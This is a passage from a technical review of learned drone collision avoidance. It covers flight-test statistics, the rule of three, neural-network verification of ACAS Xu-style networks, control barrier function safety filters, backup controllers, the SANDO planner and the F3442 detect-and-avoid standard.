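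Tan and colleagues provide the most useful measurements because they followed one policy through three stages. They trained it in a fast simulator in which the drone reaches any commanded rotation rate within one 0.03-second step. They then flew it 100 times in Gazebo with the real autopilot software, and repeated about ten of those flights with a real quadrotor.

| | Training simulator | Gazebo | Real drone |
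|---|---|---|---|
| Error in following the speed command (cost) | 0.068 | 0.077 | 0.096 |
| Collision measure (lower is safer) | 0.669 | 0.863 | 0.836 |
| Mean deepest incursion into an obstacle | 0.1 mm | 18.8 mm | none |

The mean incursion rose from 0.1 millimetres in the training simulator to 18.8 millimetres in Gazebo, the detailed simulator, where the deepest incursion was 97 millimetres. Tan and colleagues suspect that noise and the autopilot's slower response caused the increase. The collision measure on the real drone was close to the one from Gazebo, so Gazebo predicted the real flights better than the training simulator did.

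The real drone then flew a harder course of 12 legs between four cylinders, with passages as narrow as 1 metre. It reached every target, but on one leg it came 8 centimetres inside one of the virtual cylinders that the policy steers by. The physical obstacles only roughly matched these cylinders, so the drone may not have hit anything. But Tan and colleagues measure from the drone's centre, so its body would touch a real cylinder well before the recorded distance reached zero.

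Their training method helps explain why such a small gap between simulators mattered. It limits how close the drone may come to an obstacle and otherwise rewards good flying, so the policy gains nothing in training by staying farther away than the limit requires. In 95% of test flights in the training simulator, it stayed at least 18 millimetres from the obstacles, which is about as much clearance as it lost when the simulator changed. An older policy, trained with a fixed penalty for coming close, stayed at least 665 millimetres away by the same measure. It would probably have avoided an incursion after the change of simulator, but it flew less smoothly and followed its speed commands less closely. In denser scenes, it reached the goal in 58% of flights, compared with 99% for the new policy.

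Tan and colleagues suggest making the obstacles larger during training. They would have to add about 10 centimetres, plus half the drone's width, to cover the deepest incursion in Gazebo.

Zhou's policy has flown the widest range of tasks. It combines several learned policies, such as those for racing and formation flying, and a small network sets the weight of each. Eight Crazyflies flew through narrow gates with about half a metre between them, and later raced through five circular gates at up to 2 metres per second. Other groups of drones formed letters, explored an area while some members dropped out, and flew through woodland without satellite positioning.

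During the race, the clearance between the drones came close to the collision threshold of 5 centimetres. If Zhou and colleagues measured clearance between the drones' centres, two Crazyflies would touch at about 9 centimetres and could collide without crossing the threshold. If they measured it between the drones' edges, the race was safe but left almost no margin for a delay or a gust. They acknowledge that the system's safety is not formally guaranteed when sensing, positioning or communication is badly degraded.

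### What the flights have in common

The drones in these tests were small, and those whose speed is known were slow. A drone flying at 10 metres per second travels five times as far during any delay as one flying at 2 metres per second, and needs 25 times the distance to stop. *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* describes faster flights, but with a single drone among trees.

Low speed also has a disadvantage when obstacles move. In simulation, NavRL++ reached its goal among moving obstacles in 88% of runs with a top speed of 2 metres per second, but in only 81% with a top speed of 1.5, which was no faster than the fastest obstacles. The four flight tests provide little evidence of this because they mostly took place among fixed obstacles.

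None of these tests included an outside aircraft on its own course. The other drones all belonged to the same team, and they carried reflective tape, broadcast their positions or shared a policy. Choi's drones would probably treat an aircraft without tape as an ordinary obstacle, measuring its distance but not its speed. LEARN's drones would receive no messages from such an aircraft and could detect it only within 2 metres, and only if it approached from a direction their sensors cover. If the aircraft flew at 10 metres per second towards a drone flying at 2, the drone would have a sixth of a second to get out of the way.

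## What a safety guarantee can mean

Researchers may call a system safe, or even write that its safety is guaranteed, after a flight test, a simulation or a mathematical proof. They can mean any of four things:

1. Nobody saw a collision in the tests.
2. The collision rate is below a certain bound, with a stated level of confidence.
3. Every single output of the network is correct over a defined range of inputs.
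4. The network and the aircraft together never reach a collision, under a list of assumptions.

Tests can support a claim about the collision rate, but a claim about every possible input or flight requires a proof, which holds only under its assumptions.

### The rule of three

Anyone who knows how many flights ended without a collision can work out a bound on the collision rate. Suppose a policy collides in a fraction p of its flights, and the flights are independent. It then completes n flights without a collision with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

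(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 flights without a collision, the bound is 3%. Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were higher than the bound, the probability of 100 flights without a collision would be below 5%. A single collision in the 100 flights would raise the bound to about 4.7%. For very few flights, the exact formula is better than the approximation. It gives a bound of 45% for the five real flights of Choi's swarm.

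The bound holds only for flights like those in the test, and only if the policy stays the same throughout. It also fails if a team tests many policies and reports the best one. Suppose 20 policies each collide in 3% of their flights. Each has about a 5% chance of completing 100 flights without a collision, so there is a 62% chance that at least one of them does.

### A comparison with airliners

If the 100 flights last one minute each, they total 1.67 hours, and the bound is 3/1.67, or about 1.8 collisions per flight hour. That is more than a billion times the jet rate of about one collision in 650 million flight hours.

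Matching the jet rate with 95% confidence would take nearly 2 billion flight hours without a collision. Katz and colleagues put worldwide jet traffic at more than 75 million flight hours a year, so all the world's jets would need about 26 years to fly that many hours. If 1,000 computers each simulated flight 1,000 times faster than real time, they could cover those hours in 81 days, but the bound on the collision rate would apply only to simulated flights.

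The comparison is imperfect because a simulated test flight usually covers one encounter, whereas a jet spends most of its time far from other aircraft. Suppose a drone has one encounter in every 100 flight hours. A bound of 3% per encounter is then equivalent to a bound of one collision per 3,300 flight hours or so, which is still about 200,000 times the jet rate.

The jet rate also reflects all three layers of separation, not just last-minute avoidance, and it counts actual collisions rather than threshold violations. It is uncertain because it amounts to only about one collision every nine years at today's traffic. Small drones may not need to match it, since a collision between two of them endangers far fewer people. Even with these allowances, 100 flights are far too few to show that a drone is anywhere near as safe as an airliner.

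### Proofs about single outputs

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose a simple network receives only the distance x to an intruder, between 1 and 2 kilometres. It gives flying straight a score of 2x − 1 and turning a score of x + 1.6, and picks the action with the higher score. It always picks turning, because turning scores higher by 2.6 − x, which is at least 0.6 for every x in this range.

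A verification program might calculate the range of each score separately, finding 1 to 3 for flying straight and 2.6 to 3.6 for turning. These ranges overlap, so the result is inconclusive, although the network is correct. Suppose the program then splits the distances at 1.5 kilometres. In the lower half, flying straight scores at most 2 and turning scores at least 2.6. In the upper half, the limits are 3 and 3.1. Turning therefore scores higher in both halves, which completes the proof.

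Real networks need many more splits. In the most common type, each neuron is either active or inactive, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes exact proofs as impractical for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. Avoidance networks are often smaller. Early networks for ACAS Xu have become a standard test for verification programs and were still among the tasks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

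Researchers have checked whether these networks command a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A network can satisfy this property without avoiding a collision. If it alternated between left and right turns every second, the aircraft would wobble around its original course and fly into the intruder.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) compressed the tables of two simplified systems based on early ACAS X prototypes, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. In their best designs, a network reproduces at least 97% of the entries, and a small extra table stores the entries it gets wrong. Together they return the original instruction at every point of the grid, which is the most this kind of guarantee can cover. The network and extra table combined are nearly 1,000 times smaller than the original table for turns and more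 than 10 times smaller for climbs and descents.

This guarantee doesn't cover situations between grid points. It also shows only that the compressed system agrees with the original table, not that following the table keeps the aircraft apart.

### Working backwards from a collision

*Closed-loop verification* considers the network and the aircraft's motion together over time. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) attempted to prove 45 small networks safe in this way. The networks compress the table of an early ACAS Xu prototype about 1,000-fold. They are not the standardised ACAS Xu, so their failures do not show that the standard is unsafe.

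Once a second, the networks choose no turn, a weak turn of 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn of 3 degrees per second. Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every instruction exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. They defined a collision as a near mid-air collision (NMAC), here a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation. They checked for collisions only once a second, but noted that the analysis could be extended to cover the time between checks.

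Most verification programs start from the possible initial situations and work forward, because existing backward methods do not scale well, as *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) explains. Bak and Tran instead started from the collisions:

1. They divided all possible collisions into small pieces, each with a narrow range of positions, speeds and headings and a particular last instruction. The first attempt had 1,267,200 pieces.
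2. For each piece, a program calculated where the two aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. It ran the networks on those earlier situations and kept only the ones in which they would have given that instruction.
4. It repeated this from the situations that remained. If none remain, that collision can't happen. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, they are outside the system's range, and the program has found a complete flight that ends in a collision.

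Each piece still contains infinitely many situations. Bak and Tran therefore rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of combinations to test. This works for a network of any size, provided it has few input variables.

A collision in the rounded system may not happen in the original one, so Bak and Tran replayed each collision without rounding. If the replay did not end in a collision, they made the rounding finer and tried again.

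### The failures they found

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in the same situations.

In the most worrying case, an intruder was approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the ownship flew at 114. The ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path. The starting positions and speeds in the paper imply that the two would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if the ownship had flown straight. Instead, the networks commanded a right turn for 54 seconds. The ownship turned almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path, and the aircraft came within 254 feet of each other. This is an induced NMAC, which can occur even when a system has a good risk ratio.

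In another case, the ownship began a weak right turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the two aircraft still came within 309 feet of each other. Bak and Tran suggest giving the system a longer range. However, the ownship was not yet in an unavoidable collision state when it began to turn. At its speed of 140 feet per second, a strong right turn has a radius of about 2,700 feet, and the encounter's geometry implies that such a turn would have kept it about 3,000 feet from the intruder's path.

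A third failure probably came from how the networks receive angles. An intruder directly behind the ownship can be at +180 or −180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different numbers. A few seconds before the collision, when the angle jumped from one to the other, the instruction changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn.

Random testing would have missed many of these failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters with the two aircraft at the same height, and another 100 batches in which they started at different heights. The average batch had 17.07 collisions at the same height but 0.07 at different heights. At the lower rate, about 93% of batches would contain no collisions.

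The rule of three gives a bound of two collisions per million encounters for a clean batch. That bound is correct, since the measured rate was about one in 21 million, but a clean batch gives no hint that failures exist or where to look for them. Even in the same-height runs, which found far more failures, the slowest intruder in any collision flew at 928 feet per second. The backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390. (These rates describe encounters drawn evenly from the system's whole operating range, not real traffic.)

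### The part they could prove

Since many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran tried again with ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They proved that, under their assumptions, the system with rounded inputs never has a collision at these speeds. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million pieces. They found a failure in the original networks at 964 feet per second, just below this range.

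Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe for one pair of slower speeds, 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder, but that proof does not cover nearby speeds. The wider proof covers 305 to 366 metres per second, which is around the speed of sound and far faster than any delivery drone flies. It also applies only if the software on the aircraft rounds its inputs in the same way. Designers could choose to do this, and Bak and Tran suggest that it could help with certification.

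### Newer proofs

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) shows how to turn proofs about single outputs into a proof about whole flights. The method starts with a *control envelope*, a set of permitted actions for each situation. For a car following another, the envelope might permit acceleration only if the car could still brake in time at its next decision. If the car starts in a safe situation and takes only permitted actions, every later situation is also safe, so it never hits the car ahead, however long the trip. The remaining step is to prove that the network always outputs a permitted action.

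Teuber and colleagues applied this to simplified networks that avoid a level-flying intruder by climbing or descending. The networks passed when the previous instruction was "do not climb" or "do not descend", but failed for the other six previous instructions tested. In one failure, the network issued a climb instruction and then reversed it to a descent, which led to an NMAC six seconds later. The proof doesn't cover cases where the network issues no instruction. When the intruder could also climb or descend, the networks failed in the two cases they had previously passed.

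More recent work covers other kinds of vehicle. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, compared six verification programs on 12 tasks from an annual competition. Their own program combines the equations of motion and the network in one calculation, and splits the possible situations wherever the result is too imprecise. Of the eight tasks in which the required behaviour holds, it proved six, more than any of the others. No program could prove the task with a quadrotor, whose state takes 12 numbers to describe, although the proof had to cover only 50 steps and no other aircraft was involved. (Akinwande and colleagues tested a version of the tasks in which time advances in steps, so the results may differ for continuous motion.)

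*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that repairs a controller when a proof of its safety fails. Blocking the last action before a collision may be too late, so the program searches backwards for an earlier moment when a different action would still have kept the vehicle safe. It then changes the controller's action only in the affected situations and tries the proof again. This worked for one car following another, a car moving in two dimensions, and a docking task.

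A proof can cover more aircraft if it only has to hold for the next few seconds. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) flew eight quadrotors outdoors. Each drone repeatedly calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast it to the others. If two boxes overlapped, the drones took avoiding action. Each check took about half a second, mostly because of the radio. None of the drones collided, but they did not use a learned policy, and the boxes depend on a simple model of their motion.

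| | Vehicles | Motion | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bak and Tran (2022) | two aircraft | level turns at constant speed, intruder flies straight | unlimited |
| Teuber and colleagues (2024) | two aircraft | climbs and descents, intruder flies level | unlimited |
| Akinwande and colleagues (2026) | various, no encounters between aircraft | up to 12 numbers | 10 to 50 steps |
| Kresse and colleagues (2026) | cars and a docking vehicle | two-dimensional for docking and one car | fixed number of steps or unlimited |
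| Phillips and colleagues (2026) | eight quadrotors, no learned policy | simple prediction from current speed | 4 seconds |

The only proofs reviewed here of learned collision avoidance between aircraft involve one ownship and one intruder that never manoeuvres. The 2026 results add more complicated motion or more aircraft, but none covers a swarm that uses a learned policy.

### Is reMARL's safety guaranteed?

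Huang and colleagues support their claim of guaranteed safety with a geometric argument and an empirical one. The geometric argument starts from the fact that contours never pass through a peak of the potential field, but a drone can avoid the peak and still be too close to the obstacle. Every contour around a single obstacle stays outside the collision threshold only if d_safe, the radius of the plateau, is at least as large as the threshold, and the paper does not give a value for d_safe.

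The contours also move with the obstacles. Suppose an obstacle is flying at 10 metres per second towards a drone 25 metres away. For one second, the drone flies at the same speed along the contour's starting position. It moves 10 metres sideways while the obstacle comes 10 metres closer. The distance between them is then √(15² + 10²), or about 18 metres, which counts as a collision if the threshold is 20 metres.

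The next premise is that contours never cross and that the particle swarm search keeps the drones' contours a set distance apart. Contours of different heights can't cross, but they can come close together, as they do on a map where a hillside steepens. Two contours 40 metres apart on a gentle slope are only about 10 metres apart where the slope is four times as steep. As the paper defines it, the search checks the distance between the drones' positions, not between their contours along their full length.

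Two drones can also be on the same contour. Suppose they approach an obstacle side by side, one 25 metres to its left and the other 25 metres to its right. The search does not rule this out, because they are 50 metres apart. But if each follows the contour around its own side of the obstacle, they meet behind it.

The third premise, that drones using the trained policy fly along contours, is the weakest, because two drones in the paper's example leave their contours. The geometry therefore explains why the reward might encourage safe paths, but it proves nothing about the paths the drones fly.

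The empirical argument is that the minimum distances in the tests, 24.78 and 29.45, were above the threshold of 20. The rule of three could turn this into a bound on the collision rate if the paper reported the number of flights and confirmed that none ended in a collision. With 10 collision-free flights, for example, the bound would be 26%. The paper also doesn't specify whether each figure is the smallest distance across all flights or the average of each flight's smallest distance. If it is an average, the aircraft may have come closer than 20 in some flights.

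The word "guaranteed" is therefore unjustified. The published results do not show that the tests had no collisions, let alone that the collision rate is low. The policy may still be reasonably safe in its simulator, and Huang and colleagues could support a modest claim by publishing the number of flights and collisions.

A proof for one drone and one obstacle might also be feasible, because the policy network has only 256 hidden units, and Teuber and colleagues have verified networks of about that size. But the network receives 12 numbers when one obstacle is in view. Rounding each to just ten values would leave a trillion combinations, so Bak and Tran's method would need a more compact description of the encounter.

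Since no drone in reMARL observes the others, a verification program could calculate the possible paths of each drone separately and then check whether any two come too close. It would not have to check the enormous number of combined situations for a whole swarm. This method might raise false alarms, because it would ignore that all the drones react to the same obstacle. But a swarm that passed would be guaranteed to keep its drones far enough apart under the obstacle movements and model of motion used in the proof.

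## Safety filters that override the learned policy

Proving in advance that a network will always keep an aircraft safe is rarely feasible, so some designers add a safety filter, a separate program that checks the network's actions during flight before they reach the flight controller. The filter passes on any action that meets a safety condition and replaces any other with the closest action that does. Designers then don't have to prove that the network is safe, because the safety argument depends on the filter.

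In the high-speed system that Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026, the filter works on accelerations. It looks for the acceleration a that minimises

½·|a − a_policy|²

among all those that meet the condition. Computers solve problems of this kind, called quadratic programs, very quickly. This one took 0.09 milliseconds on average and never more than 0.4, so the filter adds almost no delay.

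A safety filter has to check more than the drone's next position, because a drone that is still clear of a wall may already be unable to stop before hitting it. MACA's emergency rule checked only the next position, and some flights still ended in a collision.

### Braking before a wall

Suppose a drone flies straight at a wall at 10 metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, a command takes 0.2 seconds to take effect, and the drone must stop at least 2 metres from the wall. It covers 10 × 0.2 = 2 metres during the delay and 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres while braking. With the 2-metre margin, the brake command must be issued at least 14 metres from the wall.

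A *control barrier function* turns this calculation into a condition on every action. Let x be the distance to the wall and v the speed at the moment the next command takes effect, b the strongest possible braking and m the margin. The function is

h = x − m − v²/(2b)

This is the distance the drone would have to spare if it braked as hard as possible from that moment. The *safe set* contains all states in which h is zero or more. If the drone accelerates at a (negative for braking), h changes at the rate

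dh/dt = −v − v·a/b

Full braking, a = −b, makes this rate zero, so a drone with no distance to spare can still keep h from falling any further. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −k·h

where k is a positive constant. The less distance the drone has to spare, the more slowly it may use it up, so h never falls below zero. Solving for a gives the highest acceleration the filter permits:

a ≤ b·(k·h/v − 1)

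For k = 1 per second and a speed of 10 metres per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 34 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² |
| 24 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 19 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 14 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

At a distance of 19 metres, the filter replaces a commanded acceleration of 1 with −2.5, but changes nothing if the policy is already braking at 4. With k = 2, the drone could hold its speed until 19 metres. A higher k therefore makes the filter interfere less with the policy, but the drone brakes later and harder.

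*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) gives the matching condition for software that acts in steps. After each step, h must be at least ρ times its previous value, where ρ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. For k = 1 and steps of 0.1 seconds, ρ is 0.9. This version protects the drone at the end of each step but not necessarily in between.

If the obstacle is flying towards the drone, the closing speed replaces v. An obstacle approaching at 2 metres per second raises the required distance from 14 to 18.8 metres. At 10 metres per second, the closing speed is 20, and the drone needs 4 metres for the delay, 40 for braking and 2 for the margin, or 46 in total. By the end of the manoeuvre it is flying backwards at 10 metres per second, because stopping would leave it in the obstacle's path. A filter that treated this obstacle as stationary would start full braking 32 metres too late.

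### What the guarantee assumes

The filter prevents a collision only if four premises hold:

1. The position and speed data are correct. If the drone is flying at 11 metres per second but its sensors report 10, it travels 14.3 metres before it stops, so braking from 14 metres ends in the wall.
2. The model of the drone's motion is correct. If a heavy load reduces its braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, it travels 14.5 metres and also hits the wall.
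3. The obstacle moves no faster, and turns no more sharply, than the filter allows for.
4. The drone always has an action available that meets the condition.

A tight action limit can leave no action that satisfies the stopping condition. If designers limit braking to 2.5 metres per second squared for a smoother flight, the drone needs 24 metres to stop, including its margin. If its sensor first detects the wall at 20 metres, even the strongest permitted braking fails the condition, although the drone's full braking would have met it with 6 metres to spare. The drone may still be able to turn away, so this is not necessarily an unavoidable collision state, but a filter designed only for braking can't find that manoeuvre.

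reMARL's drones can't brake at all, so a filter could only turn them. It would also need extra sensors or radio messages to keep the drones apart, because none of them observes its neighbours.

When no action meets the safety condition, some filters relax it and accept the smallest violation. Naeem and Haque relax the condition at the borders of the flight area but not for obstacles. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the filter searches for a safe action in a fixed number of steps and switches to a learned fallback policy if it finds none. Zhang's published formula always has a solution because it sets no limit on the acceleration, but the quadrotor may be unable to produce the acceleration required.

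### Three studies from 2026

Zhang's policy turns depth images into tilt and thrust commands 100 times a second. These commands change the drone's acceleration, not its speed directly, so the condition includes a second derivative:

B″ + α₁·B′ + α₀·B ≥ 0, with B = r² − r_safe²

Here r is the distance to the nearest obstacle point the camera has detected, r_safe is the distance to keep, and α₁ and α₀ are constants that the researchers tuned by trial. They compared the same system with and without the filter in eight unfamiliar simulated scenes, with 400 flights at each speed:

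| Target speed | Success without filter | Success with filter | Average speed without | Average speed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.75% | 3.03 m/s | 3.00 m/s |
| 5 m/s | 94% | 100% | 4.99 m/s | 4.90 m/s |
| 7 m/s | 52.25% | 75% | 6.99 m/s | 6.79 m/s |
| 9 m/s | 37.25% | 47.5% | 8.70 m/s | 9.00 m/s |

The filter reduced failures at every speed and never slowed the drone by more than 3%. In complex scenes, it changed the policy's command in 13% of steps. But failures include flights in which the drone got stuck as well as collisions, and the paper does not report collisions separately, so it is unknown how many collisions the filter prevented.

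More than half the flights at 9 metres per second failed even with the safety filter, which Zhang and colleagues describe as enforcing strict collision avoidance. Their proof applies only to obstacles the camera has detected and accelerations the drone can achieve. The filter's formula also uses only the drone's own velocity, so it effectively treats every obstacle as fixed. In simulation, 64 of 100 flights among dense moving obstacles succeeded, and most failures involved obstacles approaching from the camera's blind spots. The real drone completed all 10 flights with an obstacle moving at 0.5 metres per second.

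Naeem and Haque's study, from May 2026, combines a barrier function with the potential-based shaping they used in training. They trained the policy without a filter in a sparse simulated area and tested it in a much denser one with 40 fixed and 10 moving obstacles. Their filter has two parts, a barrier that keeps the drone away from obstacles and a term that pulls it towards the target. Each row of the table describes 100 flights to a fixed target and 100 to a moving one:

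| | Collisions, fixed target | Collisions, moving target | Average steps, fixed / moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone, 10 decisions a second | 4 | 3 | 75 / 119 |
| Policy and target term | 24 | 38 | 53 / 46 |
| Policy and full filter | 1 | 2 | 60 / 56 |
| Full filter, no speed limit | 0 | 0 | 60 / 56 |

The target term caused most of the collisions in the second row, so a comparison with that row overstates the barrier's benefit. The full filter had only three fewer collisions than the policy alone when the target was fixed and one fewer when it moved, which could be chance. Its clearer benefit was keeping the drone inside the flight area. Under the policy alone, the drone left that area in 22 flights with a fixed target and 10 with a moving one. Adding the barrier to the target term raised the average number of steps by 12% with a fixed target and 21% with a moving one. The true increase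 is probably smaller, because collisions cut flights short and so lower the average without the barrier.

Naeem and Haque require the drone to be at least as fast as the obstacle so that it can meet the condition. Removing the drone's speed limit eliminated the last few collisions, which is consistent with this requirement, but every real drone has a speed limit. Their filter also draws a single circle around all nearby obstacle points. If the drone is midway between two similar obstacles, this circle can be centred on the drone, and then no velocity meets the condition. The published algorithm has no step for this case.

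The third study uses a barrier function only in training. In *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, So and colleagues (July 2026) taught teams of Crazyflie drones to carry a load on cables. A network learns the barrier function along with the policy, and the training program screens out policy changes that this function predicts will lead to a safety violation. Nothing corrects the policy's actions in flight, so the study does not compare collision rates or speeds with and without a filter.

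In simulations with five drones, 76.2% of the drones met every safety constraint throughout the flight. Some violations are not collisions, because one constraint limits how far a drone may stray from its place around the load. The share of drones that met every constraint fell to 61.4% when 5% of messages were lost, and to 52.6% when the laser distances had random errors of about 4.5 centimetres. Drones trained with a fixed penalty for violations achieved similar safety and reward overall, but they delivered the load to within 10 centimetres of its target in only 59% of cases, compared with 84%.

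The paper proves that the drones stay safe between decisions if the policy always meets slightly stricter constraints and no drone strays from its commanded position by more than a known distance. About a quarter of the simulated drones broke even the ordinary constraints, so the theorem does not cover them. The real drones were on average less than 5.8 centimetres from their commanded positions, but the theorem requires a limit on the maximum distance. In the real flights, teams of three delivered the load in all 10 test layouts, and two teams flying at once avoided each other.

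### Does the policy come to depend on the filter?

If the filter is active during training, the policy may never learn to avoid obstacles by itself. At 14 metres from the wall, the filter replaces every command with full braking. Commanding full acceleration there earns the same reward as commanding full braking, so training does not favour the safe command.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) warn in *Safety Filtering While Training* that a policy can come to depend on the filter. Their remedy is to reduce the policy's reward in proportion to the square of each correction. If the policy commands an acceleration of 1 and the filter applies −2.5, the correction is 3.5 and the penalty is 12.25 times a chosen weight. The policy therefore loses reward for an unsafe command even though the filter prevents the crash.

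Yang and colleagues tested whether a learned policy comes to depend on its safety filter. A policy trained with only a filter did well while the filter stayed on, but much worse without it. When they also rewarded safe commands during training, the policy worked without a filter in a simple navigation task. They then used the same method to train a humanoid robot, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running.

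*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) gives some evidence that a policy can learn to drive more safely while a filter corrects it. The filter for a drifting car made fewer corrections as training went on. But this does not show how the car would drive with the filter off.

A policy trained without the filter may keep commanding actions that the filter blocks, which makes the drone jerk back and forth (chattering). Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that a Crazyflie drone whose policy had never trained with the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was on, while one trained with it flew more smoothly. *FAITH* (2026), which describes learned filters for other robots, also reports lower task performance and slightly worse safety when the policy did not train through the filter.

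A policy's dependence on its safety filter does no harm if the filter never fails. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and flown with the same ideal filter loses no long-run performance, provided that the filter blocks only unsafe actions. Real filters do fail, so suppose one fails in 1% of encounters. If the policy alone would collide in 1% of encounters, and the failures are independent, the aircraft will collide in one encounter in 10,000. If the policy has come to rely on the filter and would collide in half of all encounters without it, the rate rises to one in 200. The failures are also unlikely to be independent when the policy and the filter use the same camera. Developers should therefore train the policy with the filter and a penalty for corrections, then report collision rates with the filter on and off.

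### Switching to a backup controller

A simpler design leaves the policy in full control until the last safe moment and then switches to a *backup controller*, such as full braking followed by hovering. Before each step, the software checks whether the backup could still prevent a collision after the policy's next action. In the wall example, the drone covers 1 metre in a step of 0.1 seconds, so the software must switch at 15 metres instead of 14.

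The policy can be as complicated as its designers want, because they only have to verify the backup and the rule for switching. Aviation has standards for this arrangement. The switch is abrupt, however. The barrier filter with k = 1 begins to slow the drone at 24 metres, whereas the switch does nothing until 15 metres and then brakes fully. If the policy regains control as soon as the drone is safe and accelerates again, control can alternate between the policy and the backup. A learned backup, like the ones in *FAITH* and *Turning Safety into Competence*, can be more capable than braking, but it is a second network, and the designers have to verify it.

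Predictive filters, the type Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use, combine both approaches. At every step, the filter computes a series of actions that starts as close as possible to the policy's choice and ends with the drone in a region where a known controller can keep it safe indefinitely. This requires more computation, but the drone always has a complete escape plan. Hovering is a suitable end to the plan among fixed obstacles, but it may not be among other aircraft, which could fly into the drone.

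### Reserving space for every possible movement

SANDO, a planner from MIT, goes further and replaces the policy altogether. Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues (2026), in *SANDO*, reserve all the space that an obstacle could reach and let the drone fly only through what remains. The reserved space is a box that grows with time. In their flight tests, each obstacle was about 0.3 metres wide and the planner assumed a top speed of 0.6 metres per second. It also allowed 0.3 metres for errors and 0.45 for half the drone's width. One second ahead, the drone's centre must therefore stay at least

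0.15 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.45 = 1.5 metres

from the obstacle's estimated centre along at least one axis. Two seconds ahead, the distance is 2.1 metres.

SANDO reserves a box around each obstacle and enlarges it over time, because the obstacle could move farther. Reserving the largest box for the whole path would be simpler, but it would block space that the obstacle can't reach until later. In simulations with 200 obstacles, about 130 of them moving, the drone succeeded in all 10 runs with growing boxes and in 3 of 10 with the largest box throughout. Two planners that only penalise closeness to obstacles succeeded in 8 and 5 of 10 runs in the same scenes. SANDO also reserves space around areas its sensors have not yet covered, in case an obstacle comes out of them.

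The paper's theorem requires that the planner know the obstacles' top speed and not underestimate their size, that the errors in their estimated positions stay within a known bound, and that the drone follow its path exactly. The lead author, Kota Kondo, however, told MIT News that the planner needs to know only the top speed, and that given this the aircraft "is not going to crash into anything" (Zewe, 2026, *Planning system ensures a robot's flight path will remain collision-free*).

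Those extra requirements matter in practice. The planner achieved the 10-out-of-10 result when it received the obstacles' true positions. When it had to find them with a simulated depth camera, its best success rates were 80% in the easy scenes, 60% in the medium ones and 40% in the hard ones. Kondo and colleagues attribute most of the collisions to late detection. They also set the allowance for position errors to zero in the camera runs, although the positions were estimates.

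On the real drone, the average error in an obstacle's position was 0.29 to 0.43 metres in the flights where external cameras measured it, about as large as the whole allowance. The drone also typically strayed 0.2 to 0.6 metres from its path. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee does not strictly hold on this hardware. The drone had no collisions in its 12 flights among moving obstacles, but with so few flights, the 95% upper confidence limit on the collision rate is still 22%.

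If the SANDO planner can't find a new path, the drone continues along the old one and then hovers. In one flight, the planner detected an obstacle only 1.2 seconds before the closest approach, and 78% of its replanning attempts failed over the next 2.5 seconds, but the old path lasted through this period. Hovering is safe only for as long as the planner has reserved the space. After that, an obstacle may reach the drone, and there may be no new path.

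Fast intruders are a harder problem for this method. The obstacles in the flight tests moved at about 0.5 metres per second. For an aircraft that can fly at 10 metres per second, the reserved box would reach about 21 metres in every direction after two seconds, and a few such aircraft could leave the drone no free space to fly through. Kondo and colleagues suggest predicting where a fast obstacle will fly and reserving less space around that path, but the guarantee would then depend on the prediction.

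## What regulators require and what service has shown

Regulators can't check every assumption behind a proof or a safety filter, so they prefer a test that can be applied to any avoidance system, however it works. The best-known test for small drones is in *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2023), known as F3442, from ASTM International, a private standards organisation. It applies to drones up to 25 feet across that fly slower than 100 knots at low altitude, where they rarely encounter crewed aircraft. F3442 doesn't prescribe a sensor or algorithm, so neural networks and hand-written rules can be tested against the same requirements.

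### The risk ratios in F3442

A system has to meet two risk ratios, one for near mid-air collisions (NMACs) and one for losses of well clear. The limits depend on whether the intruder has ADS-B, a radio that continuously broadcasts the aircraft's position:

| Intruder | NMAC risk ratio, at most | Loss-of-well-clear risk ratio, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts with ADS-B | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Does not | 0.30 | 0.50 |

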